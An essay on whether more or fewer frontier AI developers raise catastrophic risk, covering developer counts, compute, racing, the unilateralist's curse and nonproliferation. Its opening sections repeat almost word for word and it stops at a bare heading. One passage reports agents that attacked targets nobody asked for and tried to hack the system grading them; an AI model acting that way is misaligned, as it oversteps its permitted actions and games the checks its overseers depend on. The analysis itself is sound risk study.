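# How the number of frontier AI developers affects safety risk

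## Who counts as a frontier developer and how many there are

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or close to the highest capability yet reached. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text, images and computer code. American and Chinese companies train nearly all the leading models. People who study catastrophic risk from AI disagree about whether that risk rises or falls as more companies and countries become able to train such models.

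The number of frontier developers depends on how the term is defined. In June 2026, two developers were within three months of the best released model, and at least ten were within a year of it. At a cautious guess, thousands more organisations could run a capable model that someone else had trained. People arguing about "the number of AI developers" can easily switch from one of these groups to another, but conclusions about one group do not carry over to the others.

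### What it takes to train a frontier model

A model of this kind consists of a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust during training until the outputs are good. Training takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A run of 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in early 2025, took more than twenty times as much.

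Besides the final training run, a developer pays for the experiments that come before it and the chips that serve customers afterwards. Press reports put OpenAI's spending on rented compute at $16 billion in 2025, and its president testified that the figure for 2026 would be $50 billion. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Very few organisations can raise such sums, which is the main reason there are so few frontier developers.

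Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many AI chips five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which express a mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100 processors.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
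| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The last column is based on an assumed world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, the reference case in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five used about 38% of that total. If chips take six months rather than three to get from sale to use, the total falls to about 12 million and the five's share rises to about half. Either way, much of the world's AI compute was used outside the best-known companies, for purposes such as running smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and image generators.

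The room for other developers may shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their joint share then doubles in two and a half years. Both companies rent most of their compute from cloud providers, and Anthropic has also rented an entire data centre from its rival xAI. A newcomer therefore doesn't need its own data centres, but it does need billions of dollars a year and a provider with spare chips.

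Chinese developers are missing from the table because Epoch AI began with the companies it knew best. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does count developers with fewer resources as frontier developers if their models are globally competitive, and it gives the leading Chinese companies as an example. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Poorer developers can use distillation to keep up, training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Defining frontier developers by budget therefore gives a different list of companies than defining them by capability.

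### Developers at the frontier

Older counts used a much looser test. In a 2020 survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence. They counted groups by research aim, and many were small, so the figure is only of historical interest.

Current counts of frontier developers mostly start from test scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of developers with a model above 50 points rose from two to six in six weeks. By mid-July the six were Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), China's Moonshot AI (57), SpaceXAI (54), China's Z.ai (51) and Meta (51). A cut-off of 55 would have left three of them, and a cut-off of 58 only Anthropic and OpenAI.

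Google is not on the list of six, although it probably had more compute than any of them except OpenAI. Epoch AI's capability scores would put it back, since by June they placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro above Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which made the July list. Artificial Analysis also evidently made its index harder between April and July, so a score above 50 became harder to reach. In April, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had scored models from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek at 52 to 54, yet according to the July account, only Anthropic and OpenAI had passed 50 before June.

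By mid-November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* and the company's notices of new releases. On a strict reading, then, there are three frontier developers, all American. (Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent.) For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two developers led the same index.

### Developers within a year of the frontier

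A second way to count is by capability lag, the time a developer needs to match what the leading model could already do. Since September 2024 the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year, as Epoch AI calculates, which allows a rough conversion of points into months. The leading released model in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3. A model one year behind would therefore score about 147.3. Applied to the June scores, the conversion gives this:

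| Permitted lag | Score needed | Developers that qualify | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 157.8 | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 |
| 6 months | 154.3 | the above, Google DeepMind, Meta | 4 |
| 9 months | 150.8 | the above, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot AI | 7 |
| 12 months | 147.3 | the above, DeepSeek, xAI | 9 |

Xiaomi is very probably a tenth developer within a year of the frontier, since its best model tied with Moonshot's on the Artificial Analysis index in April. Counting Xiaomi, five are American and five are Chinese. There may be one or two more that can't be identified from these scores.

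These numbers are uncertain. The 90% range for Meta's model runs from 151 to 162, which would put Meta anywhere from level with the leader to almost nine months behind. Rankings also change quickly. xAI's model in the June scores was more than ten months behind, but in July the company's Grok 4.5 ranked fourth among developers on the other index. A developer that stops releasing models drops out just as fast. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, which raised the one-year line to 152 and left DeepSeek's April model below it. All such counts are based on models that developers have released or described, so they would miss a much stronger model that a company was using privately.

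Some AI development happens outside the United States and China, but little of it is near the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts notable models, which include technical advances, widely cited work and historically significant systems. For 2025, it lists 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

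### Counting by training compute

Regulators often prefer a training compute threshold to a test score because developers know in advance how much compute they will use. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk". Epoch AI's list of models above that threshold has 33 entries and ends in mid-2025. The models come from twelve developers in four countries: seven American, three Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai), Mistral in France and the oil company Aramco in Saudi Arabia.

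This list is a poor guide to who is at the frontier. It includes Aramco and Inflection, an American start-up whose models date from 2023 and 2024, but not DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that even DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, though that estimate could be off by a factor of ten. V4 Pro scored higher on the index than any model available in early June 2025 that has an index figure here.

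## Who counts as a frontier developer and how many there are

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or close to the highest capability yet reached. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text, images and computer code. American and Chinese companies train nearly all the leading models. People who study catastrophic risk from AI disagree about whether that risk rises or falls as more companies and countries become able to train models at this level.

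The number of frontier developers depends on where the line is drawn. In June 2026, two developers were within three months of the best released model, and about ten were within a year of it. At a cautious guess, thousands more organisations could run a capable model trained by someone else. People arguing about "the number of AI developers" can easily switch between these groups, even though conclusions about one do not carry over to the others.

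### What it takes to train a frontier model

A model of this kind is a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust during training until the outputs are good. Training takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. A run of 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in early 2025, took more than twenty times as much.

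Besides the final training run, a developer pays for the experiments that come before it and the chips that serve customers afterwards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on rented compute in 2025, and testimony from its president that the figure for 2026 would be $50 billion. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The frontier is small mainly because very few organisations can raise this much money.

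Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would provide the same computing power as a developer's mix of chips.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
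|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The last column is based on a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, Epoch AI's reference case. The five together used about 38% of that total. If chips take six months rather than three to get from sale to use, the world total drops to about 12 million, and the five used about half of it. Either way, much of the world's AI compute lay outside the best-known companies, probably running systems such as smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and image generators.

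That room may not last. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of world compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples, so their joint share doubles in two and a half years. Both companies rent most of their compute from cloud providers, and Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from its rival xAI. A newcomer therefore does not need to own data centres, but it does need billions of dollars a year and a provider with spare chips.

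Chinese developers are missing from the table because Epoch AI began with the companies it knew best. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines frontier developers to include those with fewer resources whose models are globally competitive, and gives the leading Chinese companies as the example. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. One way for a poorer developer to keep up is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Choosing frontier developers by budget therefore gives a different list than choosing them by capability.

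### Developers at the frontier

Older counts used a much looser test. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum's 2020 survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, a figure of historical interest only. They counted groups by research aim, and many were small.

Most current counts of frontier developers are based on test scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several tests into a single score called the Intelligence Index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of developers with a model above 50 points rose from two to six in six weeks. By mid-July the six were Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), China's Moonshot AI (57), SpaceXAI (54), China's Z.ai (51) and Meta (51). Raising the cut-off to 55 would have left three developers, and raising it to 58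 would have left only Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google is not among the six, although it probably had more compute than any of them except OpenAI. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored higher than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which made the July list, in the capability scores Epoch AI had compiled by June. Artificial Analysis evidently made its index harder between April and July, so scores above 50 from spring and summer are not comparable. In April, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored models from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek at 52 to 54, yet according to the July account, only Anthropic and OpenAI had passed 50 before June.

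By mid-November 2026 the top of the index belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, going by Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* and the company's notices of new releases. On a strict reading, then, there are three frontier developers, all of them American. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American parent.)

### Developers within a year of the frontier

Another way to count is by capability lag, the time a developer needs to match what the leading model could already do. Since September 2024 the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year, as Epoch AI calculates, which allows a rough conversion of points into months. The leading released model in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3. A model one year behind would therefore score about 147.3. Applied to the June scores, the conversion gives this:

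| Permitted lag | Score needed | Developers that qualify | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 157.8 | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 |
| 6 months | 154.3 | the above, Google DeepMind, Meta | 4 |
| 9 months | 150.8 | the above, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot AI | 7 |
| 12 months | 147.3 | the above, DeepSeek, xAI | 9 |

Xiaomi is very probably a tenth developer within a year of the frontier, since its best model tied with Moonshot's on the Artificial Analysis index in April. That makes five American and five Chinese developers, and there may be one or two more.

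These numbers are imprecise. The uncertainty range for Meta's model is 151 to 162, which would put Meta anywhere from level with the leader to almost nine months behind. Rankings also change quickly. The xAI model in the June scores was more than ten months behind, but in July the company's Grok 4.5 ranked fourth among developers on the other index. A developer that stops releasing models drops out just as fast. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, which moved the one-year line up to 152 and left DeepSeek's April model below it. Every such count includes only models that developers have released or described, so it would miss a much stronger model that a company was using privately.

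Other countries also build models, but few of those models come near the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts notable models, a category that covers technical advances, highly cited work and historically significant systems. For 2025 it lists 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, with one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

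### Counting by training compute

Some regulators use a fixed threshold of training compute instead. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's list of models above that threshold, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 entries from twelve developers in four countries: seven American, three Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai), Mistral in France and the oil company Aramco in Saudi Arabia.

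This list is a poor guide to who is at the frontier. It includes Aramco and Inflection, an American start-up whose entries date from 2023 and 2024, but not DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which could be off by a factor of ten. Yet V4 Pro outscored o3, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year as chips improve and budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 for the later date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028.

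It is hard to tell how accurate these forecasts have been so far. Epoch AI estimates that three models released by July 2025 were trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok-3, Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4), though two of these estimates are speculative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their largest models or how long they trained them, as Stanford HAI notes, and most of the 2026 models in Epoch AI's capability scores have no compute figure.

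More models do not necessarily mean more developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on the list. A better guide to the number of frontier developers is the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 such models in 2030. The figure is 3 if only one or two developers keep up the investment, and 56 if investment spreads widely. The median is based on the count continuing to grow by about 11% a year, as it has since 2010, but that historical trend is weak.

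### Everyone who can run a capable model

Some developers publish open weights, the trained parameters of a model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model without training one themselves. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models and describes the open field as having far more. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers releases from the first weeks of 2026 by Arcee in the United States, MiniMax and Ant Group in China, Cohere in Canada and Sarvam in India, among others.

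Nobody knows how many people use open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen models passed a billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, with 153.6 million in February alone, according to the newsletter Technically. Downloads overstate the number of people, since one organisation may download the same files many times and many of the files are small models. Hardware limits who can run the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the programmer Simon Willison. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips, which is too much for a household but well within reach of a mid-sized company with a cloud account. Smaller models run on a good home computer, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from August 2025 that such models trail the frontier by a year or less.

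These users get models close to the best. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the previous December. Anyone able to host GLM-5.2, in any country with the chips or cloud access, had a model roughly as capable as the best American ones six months earlier.

### Three dangers

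Which developers to count depends on the danger. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. It is most likely to begin with the strongest systems, so the number that matters is how many developers are at or near the frontier. Loss of control could start at any of them, and each may also add to racing pressure, the incentive to spend less time or effort on safety because a rival may get ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China could end with humanity losing control of its future altogether.

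Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. A terrorist or criminal gang doesn't need to train a model, only to get hold of one that is capable enough, so the relevant count is the widest one, which includes everyone who can obtain such a model. A single company that publishes a strong model can multiply the number of potential misusers without changing the number of frontier developers.

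Concentration of power is the danger that one company or government gains lasting dominance over everyone else through its lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Having few developers seems to increase this danger, but even ten would offer little protection if one were far ahead of the other nine.

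Some people want fewer frontier developers, arguing that each additional one could cause a disaster and gives the others one more rival to race against. Others want more, because they say rivals can check one another and nobody can be trusted with such a technology alone. A third group argues that the number matters less than how far ahead the leader is and whether a common rule is in force, meaning a limit or safety requirement that binds every frontier developer at once.

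## The case that fewer developers are safer

People who want fewer frontier developers argue that it takes only one developer to cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on how states should handle very advanced AI, that "all it takes is one loss of control event to jeopardize human security." On this view, each additional developer is another place where such an event could begin and another chance that the people in charge are reckless. It also gives the other developers one more rival to stay ahead of, and one more party would have to agree to any slowdown. These four arguments are separate, so someone can accept the one about rivalry and still think that accidents have little to do with the number of developers.

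### More chances of an accident

Suppose that every developer has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period, independently of the others. All n developers avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, that chance is 5% for one developer, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. Nobody has measured p for any developer, so the 5% is only an illustrative assumption.

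Under the same formula, each of twenty developers would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.26% for the group to be as safe as one developer with a 5% risk.

This argument depends heavily on developers' failures being independent. Developers train similar kinds of model by similar methods, and some train on the outputs of others, so a flaw in one company's models may well exist in its rivals' models too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. He writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A shared weakness would explain that pattern, but so would separate mistakes at several companies.

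A simple way to allow for shared causes is to split each developer's 5% into a part that strikes all developers at once and a part that strikes each one separately. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

| Developers | No shared cause | Shared cause of 2.5% | Shared cause of 4% | Entirely shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
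| 10 | 40% | 25% | 14% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | 22% | 5% |

If all of the risk is shared, twenty developers are no more dangerous than one. Correlation therefore weakens the case for having fewer developers without making any single developer safer. The right value of n is also disputable. Three developers led the field in November 2026, and about ten were within a year of the frontier in June. In the column with no shared cause, n = 3 gives 14% and n = 10 gives 40%.

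In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply the same reasoning to types of catastrophe, such as misuse and a gradual takeover by AI systems. If these are independent, each adds to the total risk, and a lone developer would still face all of them after its rivals closed down.

### The least careful developer

Developers surely differ in how careful they are, although the accident arithmetic treats them as the same. A larger field is more likely to include a reckless one. If one in ten organisations able to build frontier models would be reckless, the chance of at least one reckless developer is 27% in a field of three and 65% in a field of ten.

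A single reckless developer can add more risk than all the others combined. If nine developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 30% chance, the total risk is 36%, assuming the risks are independent. Removing the tenth developer lowers the total to 9%, while removing one of the other nine lowers it by less than a percentage point. This is therefore an argument for keeping out particular developers, and reducing the number of developers helps much only if it removes the riskiest ones. If a government removed half of these ten developers at random, the reckless one would have a 50% chance of remaining.

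Misuse works in much the same way, except that the adversary can choose which developer's model to use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that an adversary who faces good safeguards at one company can switch to another company's less secure system. The weakest safeguards on any sufficiently capable model therefore set the level of protection for everyone. If the developer of that model has published its weights, nobody can tighten the safeguards afterwards.

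### Rivalry and agreement

OpenAI stated the worry about rivalry in its 2018 charter. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would turn into a race that left too little time for safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means in the charter highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.)

Four years later, in late 2022, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to fast-track a competing product. Two weeks later the company released ChatGPT. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account to Reuters, whose story appeared in The Indian Express as *Anthropic v. OpenAI*. The account is good evidence that rivalry can bring a release forward, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI skipped any safety work. One rival was enough to have this effect, so cutting the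 field from ten developers to two might leave much of the pressure in place. Game theorists have modelled how much each extra rival adds, and their results depend on their assumptions.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies write that AI could soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a scientist who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control".

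Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar pressure on governments. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. They argue that officials in an AI race might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind an enemy. They call it "global Russian roulette" when several powers take that gamble.

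The accident formula with a fixed p understates the effect of adding developers if rivals make one another less careful. For example, if having four rivals doubled each developer's risk from 5% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe with five developers would be 41% instead of 23%.

Developers could relieve the pressure by slowing down together, but that gets harder as their number grows. Three developers form 3 pairs and twenty form 190, and in any pair one developer may suspect the other of cheating. Counting pairs exaggerates the problem within a single country, where one law can bind every company, but it is more accurate for dealings between countries.

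Amodei's plan for slowing down gets harder as it includes more parties. Anthropic could commit on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He writes that common limits for companies in democratic countries would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones only "to the extent this is possible". Sharma reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all welcomed the essay within days, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. A handful of American-owned companies can evidently agree on a principle quickly, but about half of the developers within a year of the frontier are Chinese.

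### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a larger group can do more harm than a smaller one even if everyone in it is careful and wants only the common good.

In their model, each of several parties can alone take an action that affects them all. Each party wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the action's true value, V*, so each party forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and optimistic ones are no more common than pessimistic ones. If the action is in fact harmful, each party has a probability p of misjudging it as good, and the chance that at least one of N parties acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the same formula as for accidents, except that p is now the probability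 of an honest mistake.

If an action's true value is −1 and each party's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error (mean zero, standard deviation 1), each party has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four parties and 82% with ten.

The group goes wrong because the member with the most optimistic estimate decides whether the group acts. As a group grows, the average of its members' estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate rises further above it. If nine parties hold back and the tenth acts, the nine have prevented nothing. Commercial developers should do worse than the altruists in the model because they profit from going ahead.

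Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

The same problem arises in reverse when an agreement needs everyone's consent. The party most pessimistic about the agreement then decides the outcome, as when one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution that the others support. One developer could likewise block a pause in AI development that required every developer's consent, even if they all cared only about safety.

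One remedy is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though this can be slow, they may still disagree, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. A party can also correct for the curse privately, by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, when there are two parties, each should act only if it estimates the action's value at more than 0.54. With four parties, the threshold rises to 1. Finally, each party can keep its own opinion but follow a law, a vote or a designated decision-maker. American microbiologists took this route in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and a conference the next year produced guidelines.

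None of these remedies reduces the number of parties. In the example above, five parties acting separately go wrong 58% of the time and a single decision-maker 16% of the time, but a binding majority vote among the five goes wrong only 3% of the time. In this model, then, a vote among five developers is better than merging them into one. But somebody has to enforce the vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that obeying national laws only moves the curse from developers to countries, since the most optimistic country will permit what the others forbid. Without an authority over all the developers, having fewer of them is a second-best solution.

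*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that sufficiently rational parties largely escape the unilateralist's curse because they adjust for it. Bostrom and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that real people can do the calculation. The calculation also typically requires each party to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and developers don't know what their rivals' unreleased models can do.

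*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the other criticism, which relies on a concession in the original paper. Much historical progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, so it isn't clear that more conformity would have helped. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were probably too deferential, which made some defiance useful. For catastrophic risks, a further answer is that a society can benefit from its mavericks on average only if it survives their mistakes.

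### A secret with more than one finder

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They see no immediate threat to the public. The US National Security Agency nevertheless called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

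Keeping the weaknesses secret works only as long as everyone who finds them does so. Two companies reached these results separately, which suggests that any developer with a similar model could too. The companies seem to expect this, since they write that "American labs are not the only research labs". If ten developers found the weaknesses and each had an independent 5% chance of publishing, leaking or exploiting them, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%.

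Finders can also disagree in good faith about what to publish. In July, Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its researchers had discovered with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Publishing in July and withholding in December are both defensible, but each decision rests on a judgement about harm that another finder might not share. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep an attack secret so that it could read other countries' messages, a motive that the model of the curse does not include.

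The weaknesses need to stay secret only until defenders have switched to newer standards. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The period before the switch would be safer if fewer developers could find the weaknesses, but they are in the mathematics, so someone else could discover them at any time. The companies also argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. A policy that stopped a careful developer from looking for weaknesses but left a hostile one free to do so would make things worse.

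### Ways to reduce the number

The simplest way to reduce the number of developers is through mergers. If five developers each have an independent 5% risk of causing an accident, merging two of them lowers the chance of at least one accident from 23% to 19%. This assumes that the merged company runs a single programme that is as safe as either of the old ones. If it keeps both programmes, there are as many chances of an accident as before.

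OpenAI's charter contains a promise that would have a similar effect. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise applies to the last stage of a race, when the temptation to cut corners is presumably greatest. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shares its values and is close to success, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

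*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, omits the promise, which Euronews (2026) took to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman does expect periods in which OpenAI must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That commitment is weaker because it has no specified trigger and does not require anyone to stop competing. OpenAI's website still carried the charter after the new principles appeared, so it is unclear whether the promise still applies.

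A government could go further and put all frontier development into one project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how the United States might do this without formally nationalising any company. The project could use so much of the necessary compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. The government would then have only one domestic developer to supervise, and that developer would have no domestic rival pushing it to hurry. The paper also warns that an insufficiently cautious and secure project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. Centralising would also give one government a great deal of power.

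Some advocates of a single project want it for reasons other than safety. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Such a project would reduce the number of American developers but increase the pressure to hurry.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a monopoly and call their plan a "Multipolar Strategy", but it includes nonproliferation, which is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, require owners to report resales and send inspectors to check that the chips were where they should be. The chips could also report their own location and shut down if someone moved them to an unauthorised country. Companies would guard model weights well enough to keep terrorist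 groups and disloyal employees from stealing them. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out the most capable states is implausible, partly because American companies depend on Chinese researchers who would struggle to get security clearances.

Countries would also agree not to publish the weights of any model with the abilities of an expert virologist. For models that the public can use, the plan relies on filters, identity checks and government tests of the safeguards. These measures would reduce the number of people who can misuse a capable model while leaving several frontier developers in place.

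The case for nonproliferation depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues think it does in biology, because an engineered virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. They say the same of power and water systems, whose software can go unpatched for years. Where defenders have the advantage, they would let the technology spread widely. They say nonproliferation can gain time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, but accept that it won't prevent misuse permanently.

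In 2026, more prominent people share the worries behind this position than support its conclusion. The 1,171 employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research, but they do not ask for fewer developers. Amodei's three steps would regulate existing companies. Hassabis wants an industry-wide body to test frontier models, and Musk wants competitors to review one another's models before release. Altman opposes a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues fear a race between states, but they recommend responding with unilateral and cooperative work on safety.

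### Whether a single project would start a race

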